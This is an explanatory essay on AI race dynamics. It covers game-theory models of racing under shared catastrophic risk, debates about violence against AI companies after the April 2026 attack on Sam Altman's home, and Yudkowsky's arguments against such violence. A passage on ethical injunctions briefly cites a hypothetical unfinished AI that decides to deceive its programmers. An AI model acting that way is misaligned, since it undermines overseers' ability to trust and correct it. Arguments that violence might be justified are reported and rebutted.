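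Some of the evidence had been available earlier. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no deployed intercontinental missiles. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but the flights had not covered the whole country, and he didn't want to reveal them by publishing the results. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, because much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from an industry that would benefit from a race.

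Kennedy's administration learned in its first year that the Soviet Union did not lead in missiles, but still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders now faced a real gap in America's favour. In 1962 they tried to narrow it by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

These two cases are famous because the fears were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such fears are wrong. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals, and someone who dismisses every warning will eventually be surprised. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one that August.

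In both cases, the racers eventually learned that their rival was far behind, but they carried on. The stronger lesson is that anyone who joins a race out of fear of a competitor should decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop. That evidence may be harder to get with AI. A satellite can photograph a missile site or a large data centre, but it can't show how capable a model is or what its developers plan to do next.

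### Whether joining raises the total risk

The argument for racing to win depends on whether joining the race raises the total risk or only changes who wins. Even if somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, an extra competitor can affect how soon that happens and how many others take part.

To compare the two effects, suppose a good outcome is c times as likely if the careful actor wins as it is if a rival wins. Let q be the actor's chance of winning if it joins, and let a be the fraction by which the faster race cuts everyone's chance of a good outcome. If that chance is s when the actor stays out, joining changes it to s(1 + q(c − 1))(1 − a). So joining helps only if

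(1 + q(c − 1))(1 − a) > 1

The original chance of a good outcome, s, is one minus the baseline risk, and it cancels out when we compare joining the race with staying out. Suppose a careful company has a one in four chance of winning, and its winning would double the chance of a good outcome. It should join only if joining cuts the chance of a good outcome by less than 20 percent, whoever wins. That threshold is the same whether the baseline risk is 50 percent or 95 percent.

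A high baseline risk matters only because it leaves more room for a careful winner to make a difference. If the world has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe with a careless winner, a perfect winner can raise that chance by only a quarter, but it could multiply a 5 percent chance by 20. However, someone who puts the risk at 95 percent because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence should expect a careful winner to fail nearly as often as a careless one. For that person c is close to 1, and hardly any acceleration is worth accepting.

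The history of the AI companies suggests that the acceleration is substantial. DeepMind's founders were worried about the dangers of AI in 2010. The founders of OpenAI did not trust DeepMind to win, the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, and Elon Musk started xAI after leaving OpenAI. Each group could believe it was only offering the world a better winner, but together they increased the number of leading laboratories from one to four. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and rushed to release a competitor. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

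There is some evidence, however, that a company in the middle of a crowded field may change the pace of AI development very little. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the first half of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT within months, so Anthropic's restraint gained little time.

A leader's pace affects its rivals more than a follower's does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If that is right, the first premise partly fails for the United States, because slowing down would also delay the rival system it fears.

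Defenders can reply that a, the cut in everyone's chances, leaves out the good that a careful competitor does. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced, and governments have drawn on them for regulation. This is the best evidence for Amodei's race to the top. If such influence makes rivals safer by as much as the added speed makes them more dangerous, then joining only affects who wins. But a company can adopt a framework without reducing the risk, and Anthropic has since withdrawn the promise to pause that made its own framework demanding. Amodei believes that the existence of a company run in this way can lower the overall risk, but nobody can observe the world without Anthropic to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will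 turn out well if everyone does their job.

The case for speed also weakens once an actor is ahead. Suppose a careful leader has a 70 percent chance of winning and could raise it to 80 percent by going faster. If a good outcome is twice as likely when the leader wins as when a rival does, the extra speed is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a good outcome, whoever wins, by less than about 5.6 percent. A leader that wants to use its lead for safety work, as the third premise assumes, also has to slow down at some point, and defending the lead takes time away from that work.

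## Game-theory models of racing under a shared catastrophe

A leader in the AI race that slows down to work on safety has to guess whether its rivals will slow down too, and they have to guess the same about the leader. Game theorists model such choices by giving each player a payoff for every combination of choices, then looking for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The models of the AI race seem to contradict one another. In one, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether players race, while in others a bad enough catastrophe makes pausing the best choice even for a selfish player.

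### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to finish the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest-scoring team wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

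Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which happens at

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Extra rivals lower s because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

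Information about skill also raises the risk of disaster. The table shows this risk, calculated from the model's formulas, when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In the model, when each team knows only its own skill, a weak team cuts corners on safety to make up for its weakness. When everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Teams take fewer risks when they are less hostile to each other. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the chance of catastrophe from 33 to 19 percent when skill is private, and from 42 to 23 percent when it is public.

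Adding rivals can lower the risk of catastrophe. When µ is 10, skill matters far more than corner-cutting. If each team also knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The model has no baseline risk, because a fully careful winner never causes a disaster. A disaster is also never worse than a hated rival's success, so the model leaves out a state that would rather lose the race than risk extinction.

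### A catastrophe that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in 2025 and which he revised in May 2026, the finance researcher David Tan allows the catastrophe to be as bad as one likes. Two players can each deploy AGI, and whoever does so first is the leader. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it is misaligned, and both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

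Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first once leading is worth more than following. The term for the catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it disappears from the comparison. This is the cancellation effect. What remains is a threshold for the prize,

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which does not contain D.

Suppose the cost is 10, the AGI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Each player then wants to go first once the prize is worth more than 20. But if D is 100, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 120. Between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

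For instance, if the prize is 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 50. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects to lose 460 and the follower 500. Going first is still better by 40, and the suicide region now runs from 20 to 1,020.

The probability of catastrophe, unlike its size, does not cancel out. If the chance of alignment falls from 50 to 20 percent, the threshold for going first rises from 20 to 50, because a misaligned AGI brings no prize. A higher baseline risk therefore makes players somewhat less eager to deploy, although the suicide region still widens.

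Tan argues that a "warning shot", a limited and survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if the players conclude from the disaster only that D is larger. If they also conclude that their own systems are less likely to be aligned, the model implies that they will wait for a bigger prize.

D also returns to the decision if a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. With S at 0, the advantage of leading becomes

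π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With D at 1,000 and a five-point difference in safety, it is worth 50, five times the cost of deploying, so this player would go first even if the prize were worthless. A player who believed its rival was five points safer would have an equally strong reason to let the rival win, but hardly anyone in the race says that a competitor is safer.

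The cancellation requires that waiting not reduce the chance of catastrophe. A country that holds back from a nuclear first strike usually keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. But in Tan's race, a player that holds back lets its rival deploy, with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan derives the threshold for going first by comparing leading with following, and doesn't compare either with a world in which both players wait. Tan defends this by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which each player takes its rival's acceleration for granted.

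### Changing the payoffs

One remedy is to make the leader pay for a catastrophe separately. Before deploying, it would place money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower owes nothing, so this cost does not cancel out. Tan finds that the liability has to equal 2D to make the leader as cautious as someone who counts both players' losses. In the example with D at 100, that raises the threshold for going first from 20 to 220.

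Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of human extinction. He thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people survive, and that even a smaller deposit would discourage some reckless deployment.

Another remedy is a "windfall clause", under which the winner would promise part of its gains to the others. With D at 100, the follower's share must be about 45 percent to have the same effect as the full liability. At 50 percent, nobody gains by going first. In the model, the winner always keeps its promise, but a real winner with the power to dominate everyone else could break it.

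*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme funded by the gains from the race. Part of the money would go to safety research, which would raise the prize needed to make players rush and lower the prize needed to make deployment worth the risk. The suicide region between those two thresholds would therefore shrink.

Tan's simplified model assumes that the two players are identical except in the version with the saviour premium, that they suffer equally from a catastrophe, and that they cannot choose how much to spend on safety. It also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment, so it does not predict when anyone will deploy.

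### When pausing is in each state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms both states by C. It can happen only if the winner raced, in which case its probability is 15 percent, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state's odds of winning depend on its relative capabilities and improve if it races.

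Consider two equally capable states for which losing is worth nothing, so W is 1. With the model's lower setting for uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time. Its expected gain from safe wins goes up from 0.5 to 0.695, but the risk of catastrophe goes up from zero to 12.3 percent. Racing is worthwhile only if

0.195 > 0.123C

so C has to be below about 1.6.

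If the rival is already racing, pausing lowers the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent, because the rival will probably win and bring its own 15 percent risk. The state should then pause only if C is above about 8.9. A state with a C that high would prefer a gamble between a safe win and catastrophe to a safe loss only if the chance of winning were at least about 90 percent.

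These thresholds help to define the model's four "worlds".

| World | What the states do | C for equal states |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The stronger state pauses and the weaker one races | Never |

Subversion requires one state to be more capable than the other. Suppose the stronger state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Under the model's formulas, the stronger state pauses once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

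A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers the thresholds, because racing then does less to improve a state's odds of winning.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see C as higher, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes governments have set up since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but nobody has measured whether any government's C is closer to 1 or to 9.

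The model's assumptions favor pausing. If both states pause, one of them still wins, and the resulting superintelligence carries no risk. This describes a slow, perfectly successful project better than a moratorium. The states also choose only once, and the loser stops when the other wins.

### Two ways for a race to be stable

Advocates of a national race usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) tests this with a simple model. The first country to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates.

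Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

before the cost. If this is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium, and a country that trusts its rival to be cautious has no reason to cheat. With A at 1, B at 0.3 and x at 20 percent, the switch happens when c is 0.21.

Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases. Once one country accelerates, both incur c whatever the other does, so c does not affect the other's decision, just as D does not in Tan's model. This follows from the assumption that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among the model's limits, along with its use of two identical countries that share the same view of the risks.

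They also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly and AGI may arrive in any round. Even if accelerating would be tempting in a single round, cooperation can last when cautious development brings higher returns before AGI arrives. But those returns count for less as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, so cooperation becomes harder to maintain.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. In his models of the United States and China, repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry worse. He finds that cooperation could become possible once the players also consider existential risks that build up over time.

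Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states that put survival first face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants to cooperate but needs assurance that the other will. The online post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, then tests whether one side would gain by building it alone. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

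A reader of the post pointed out that leaders who hope superintelligence will cure ageing may not see the stakes this way. The test also shows only that a mutual pause could last once both sides trusted it, not how two states already racing would reach such a pause.

### How much risk one player adds

These models differ mostly in what happens to the risk when one player changes its decision. Suppose winning is worth 1, a safe loss 0.3 and a catastrophe −C. An actor that races wins half the time, and if it stays out, its rival wins.

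First, let the risk of catastrophe be 60 percent whether or not the actor races. Racing is worth

0.4 × 0.65 − 0.6C = 0.26 − 0.6C

where 0.65 is the average of winning and losing safely. Staying out is worth

0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6C = 0.12 − 0.6C

Racing is better by 0.14, even if C is a billion. The actor can't affect the catastrophe, so its decision depends only on who wins if things go well.

Now suppose the risk is 50 percent if the actor stays out and 60 percent if it races. Racing is still worth 0.26 − 0.6C, but staying out is worth 0.15 − 0.5C, so racing is better only if C is below 1.1. An actor that considers extinction even slightly worse than victory is good should usually stay out. The risk in the race is 60 percent in both cases, and the answer differs only because of the ten points of risk that the actor adds by racing.

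The same calculation gives these results for other risks.

| Risk if the actor stays out | Risk if it races | When racing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | For every C |
| 0% | 10% | C below 2.85 |
| 50% | 60% | C below 1.1 |
| 85% | 95% | Never, if catastrophe is worse than nothing |
| 60% | 50% | For every C |

The decision depends on the difference between the first and second columns, and "we are probably doomed anyway" describes only the first. For the same ten percentage points of added risk, a higher baseline makes racing less attractive, because there are fewer safe futures in which winning is worth anything. Ten points are a tenth of the chance of survival when that chance is 100 percent, and two thirds of it when it is 15 percent.

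In the last row, the saviour's case, the actor's participation makes the world safer. A larger C then strengthens the argument for racing, provided the lower figure already accounts for any rushing the actor causes among its rivals.

Tan's result also appears as an extreme case of Roussel and colleagues' model. Suppose the risk from racing is 60 percent instead of 15, with equal states and W still at 1. In the model, the more precautions a state gives up, the more speed it gains by racing, so a racing state now beats a paused one more than 99 percent of the time. Pausing while a rival races is nearly useless because it lowers the risk only from 60 to 59.9 percent, and a state should do it only if C is above about 133. But the higher risk also makes an agreement more attractive, and a mutual pause is now stable for any positive C.

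Risk deters players more reliably when they can escape it by being careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which an unsafe developer risks only its own payoff. If each player must keep to one policy, both play unsafe when the risk is below about 52 percent and both play safe when it is above about 92 percent. Between those figures, either result is stable. At a 95 percent risk, a player does better by playing safe even if its rival is unsafe, because the rival's disaster doesn't harm it as a shared catastrophe would.

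Most of these models also assume that only the winner's AI matters. If two developers each finish a system with an independent 40 percent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 64 percent, and it falls to 40 percent if one of them stays out. With the payoffs in the example, racing is then better only if C is below about 0.23.

### Choosing a speed

Real developers can speed up or slow down at any time and watch what their rivals do, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

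If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but a lasting joint slowdown is not when competitors start level. If it is moderate, either racing or keeping pace with safety can be an equilibrium. If it is high, keeping pace with safety is still an equilibrium, but racing is not. More danger therefore encourages restraint, the opposite of what Tan's suicide region suggests.

The result differs from that of Tan's model because the rival responds. If one firm stops and its competitor continues, the competitor soon becomes the leader. The leader's speed then determines the danger, and since a disaster would destroy its profits too, it has a selfish reason to stop. A player in Tan's model cannot rely on its rival to stop, because the rival deploys whatever happens.

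As a rough calculation, suppose the firms' profits would grow by 4 percent a year if both raced, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms moved only as fast as safety, their profits would grow by 2 percent a year with no danger. If the risk from racing is the same however far they get ahead of safety, they do better by both keeping to that slower pace once the risk exceeds about 2 percent a year.

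Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide their newest systems for a while, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals raised the danger, but the teams in their model chose their precautions only once, so they could not use that information to respond to each other's moves.

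The model may make cooperation look easier than it is, because it has only two firms and no danger as long as their capabilities stay behind safety. But it also assumes that firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three laboratories would move if they competed than if they followed a common rule. The period studied runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories raced, they would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff would extend it to 69 months and reduce that chance to 4.1 percent.

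The difference arises because each laboratory wants to beat the others to the commercial prize, and because each counts only its own share of the damage that a catastrophe would do to all three. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk, but this figure depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. This gives some support to Tan's suggestion of sharing the prize, since liability alone would leave the contest in place.

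These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Gan takes the 75 percent and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the speed he assumed. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, produces that speed. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does.

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk, because its research was adding to it. But its rivals slow down only partly, so the world benefits much less than it would if the same limit applied to all three laboratories.

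## Violence, lawbreaking and the enforcement of a ban

The difference between slowing one laboratory and limiting them all also matters for proposals to use force. Premise 6, that no moral or legal constraint rules the gamble out, is hardest to defend when the gamble involves force, because almost everyone would condemn an attack on a company's staff whatever the attacker expected from AI.

### The charge against people with high estimates

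Critics often say that people with high risk estimates don't act as their beliefs imply. They argue that someone who really thought a few companies were about to kill everyone would be willing to use violence against those companies. Since people with high estimates condemn violence, the critics conclude that they don't believe what they say, or that they do and some of them will eventually act on it. In one online discussion, a participant who denied calling for violence still thought it inconsistent of "doomers" not to discuss it. The participant argued that if doom is nearly certain, anything that prevents or slows it is worth pursuing on expected value grounds.

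HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* argues that sincerely expecting a technology to end the species is dangerous because it can make almost any act seem justified. It compares people with this belief to members of apocalyptic movements. It accepts that violence motivated by the belief is uncommon, but says this is because few people hold it intensely enough to kill for it. Another possible explanation is that most people who hold it intensely think violence would make things worse.

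Both versions of the charge assume that violence would reduce the danger. Calculating the expected value of a violent act requires an estimate of its effects, which a high baseline risk doesn't provide.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

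A *Criminal Complaint* by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) describes a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. In one part, the writer discussed the risk AI poses to humanity, under a title that referred to "our impending extinction". In another, he said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and named executives and investors at AI companies. The last part was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The writer also said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. If Moreno-Gama wrote this, he inferred, as the critics do, that a person who truly believes in the danger will prove it by violence.

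Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

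State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes, and federal prosecutors added charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. In May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender said he had been campaigning for peaceful measures and was having a mental health crisis, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. She accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case to gain a billionaire's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted.

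On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyer was not seeking this at the time. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. If she is right, the case is poor evidence about how the same beliefs affect people who are well.

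*On AI Doom*, a blog post written the month after the attack, points out that his beliefs were not far from those of many leading figures in the industry he is accused of attacking, including Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. People hostile to AI can also turn violent without expecting it to cause extinction. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots into the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

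Two researchers on extremism, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, warned in The National (2026) against treating organised opposition to data centres or calls for regulation as anti-technology extremism. Lubrano thinks that listening to people's concerns could reduce extremism. If he is right, trying to silence everyone with a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe could be a mistake even if the only goal is to prevent attacks.

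### Yudkowsky's reply

In the same month as the attack, Yudkowsky (2026) replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people who expect extinction have no reason to endorse unlawful violence, because it would not prevent extinction. He argued that an attack on any one person or company would leave the rest of the industry running. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it had planned to buy.

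When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. This was a partial test of whether removing a lab's leader stops its work. Even a lawful removal, by a board with full authority over the company, would probably have moved the work elsewhere.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success helps. Stopping one coal-fired power station leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, but he argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly.

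He also argues that desperation doesn't make an act effective. Killing puppies does not cure cancer, so a parent who is 99.9 percent sure their child has terminal cancer has no more reason to do it than one who is 10 percent sure. The earlier rule for plans that can backfire also rules out any act with no chance of rescuing a doomed world, whatever the baseline risk. If the default chance of survival is 5 percent and the act has a 10 percent chance of ruining a world that would otherwise have survived, it lowers the chance of survival to 4.5 percent.

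Some commenters thought the puppies made the comparison too easy, because an attacker would more likely reason that Altman is helping to drive the race, so removing him would gain time, or that fear would discourage other people from taking part. One of them suggested that a closer comparison would be someone who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer, since that target has at least some supposed connection to the disease.

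If delay has any value, the chance that an attack helps prevent catastrophe is not exactly zero, so the case against violence must also include the harm an attack does to better plans. Suppose the baseline risk is 90 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Delaying the entire industry by a week would then add about 0.17 percentage points to the chance of survival. But if nearly all of the 10 percent chance of survival depends on a treaty, an attack that made the treaty one fiftieth less likely would subtract about 0.2 points. An attack on one person also seems unlikely to delay the whole industry by even a week.

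Much depends on how the public reacts. Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, especially in countries with working police forces. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, which are very different goals from regulating an industry.

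Readers of the essay disputed this evidence. One thought that successful violent movements later hide or excuse what they did, and gave the American Revolution as an example. Another replied that the revolutions people cite mostly happened in states without effective policing. A third, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work, 80 percent confident that violent ones don't, and only 40 percent confident that violent ones backfire. A critic of that review suspected that researchers would be reluctant to publish a paper showing that violence succeeds.

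The evidence that peaceful protest works is therefore stronger than the evidence that violence always backfires, and it is enough to favor peaceful protest over violence.

Yudkowsky also answers the critics' suggestion that a belief must be insincere if its holders stay peaceful. In 1945 many people expected atomic weapons to spread and countries to eventually use them. They did not attack uranium mine owners to prove their sincerity, because this would not have removed the incentive to build bombs. Many of them worked on international controls instead. If a belief did lead to violence, that would be a reason to worry about its effects, but it would not be evidence that the belief was false.

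### If an act of violence would work

A reply based on ineffectiveness gives no reason for restraint to someone convinced that a particular act would succeed. Yudkowsky chose this argument partly because he expected moral appeals to leave some readers unconvinced, but the moral arguments matter most for readers he hasn't persuaded that such acts are ineffective.

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) defines an ethical injunction as a rule against doing something even when it seems right. His example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where the murder is right. He gives two reasons for such rules. People's judgement is corruptible, above all when they conclude that the greater good requires a crime, and some kinds of action usually seem to turn out well but occasionally cause a disaster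 that the person never considered.

*Ethical Injunctions* argues that allowing for these problems and calculating again may not be enough, even for a careful person. It gives the example of an unfinished AI that decides it should deceive its programmers. That decision suggests that something has gone wrong with the AI's goals. Its programmers would want it to shut down automatically, without reconsidering, because the same faulty goals would guide its second thoughts. A person who has just concluded that they ought to kill someone is in a similar position. Yudkowsky advises people to decide whether they are wiser than their ethics before they are tempted to violate them.

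Yudkowsky does not claim that such rules hold in every case. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic research. A watchman had found them on board and let them stay, but their leader, Knut Haukelid, did not warn him in case it endangered the mission. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it", though he thinks Germany would very likely have failed to build a bomb anyway. But Haukelid was fighting an occupying army and had approval from his superiors in London, so the case gives little support to a private citizen in peacetime who answers to nobody.

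A different answer is that people have a right not to be harmed, even for the sake of a better result. Some philosophers think this right can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and extinction is the obvious case. But the stakes are so large that a right with any fixed threshold offers almost no protection. Suppose killing one innocent person is as bad as a million ordinary deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a killing would still seem justified to anyone who believed it would reduce the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Nobody can measure effects that small. To protect people in practice, the right must either be absolute or require something close to proof that the act would work.

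An attacker might reply that the head of an AI company is not innocent, because he is endangering everyone. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued more broadly that when people have no other recourse, we should neither expect nor hope that they will all refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Most accounts of self-defence allow force against a person responsible for a deadly threat, but only if it would stop the threat and nothing less harmful would. An attack on a replaceable executive fails the first condition, and fails the second too while campaigning and legislation remain possible. It would also endanger neighbours, guards and relatives who are not responsible for the threat.

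American law sets similar conditions. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled on protesters who had disrupted a tax office because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. A necessity defense required them to show that they chose the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that they could reasonably expect their act to prevent it directly, and that they had no legal alternative. The court decided that indirect protests like theirs could never qualify. Some people still break the law in such protests, openly and peacefully, and accept the punishment. Most of the arguments against violence do not apply to them.

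The value of being predictable is another reason for restraint, whether or not a particular act would succeed. If people with high estimates of the risk were known to use violence whenever they judged the stakes high enough, everyone else would have to treat them as a threat. Officials would hesitate to meet them, and companies would hesitate to employ them. Much of the damage would come before anyone had acted, as in Critch's objection to planning pivotal acts.

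A rule that allows people to use violence based on their own forecasts would also allow it for people with the opposite forecast. Someone convinced that superintelligence would cure ageing could regard anyone who delays it as responsible for mass death. Both sides are safer if neither accepts such a rule.

None of these answers fully covers the case of a person who knows for certain that one killing would save everyone. Many people would say that the killing would be permissible in that case, but nobody in the debate about AI has that knowledge.

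### Strikes to enforce a treaty

Yudkowsky accepts some uses of force. He wants states to enforce a treaty that would halt the development of more powerful AI. He distinguishes this from private violence by comparing it to taxation. Taxes ultimately depend on force, but people know the rules and can pay to avoid being shot. He says such force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

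Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 *Time* article that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His newer essay uses the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the great powers should first tell it to shut the data centre down, then destroy it with conventional weapons if it refused. He doesn't expect North Korea to respond with nuclear weapons, but thinks fear that it might should not stop the strike. He says critics have misquoted him as calling for people to bomb data centres, and he rejects any first use of nuclear weapons.

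This policy is still a gamble by the definition used so far, because its worst result is much worse than that of doing nothing about one data centre. Supporters see three important differences between it and a desperate scheme. A country that understands the threat can avoid a strike by obeying, so if the policy works, nobody has to carry out a strike. Several governments would have to agree on the policy, which reduces the danger that the most optimistic one decides for all. And unlike an attack on one company, a ban that applied everywhere could prevent a catastrophe.

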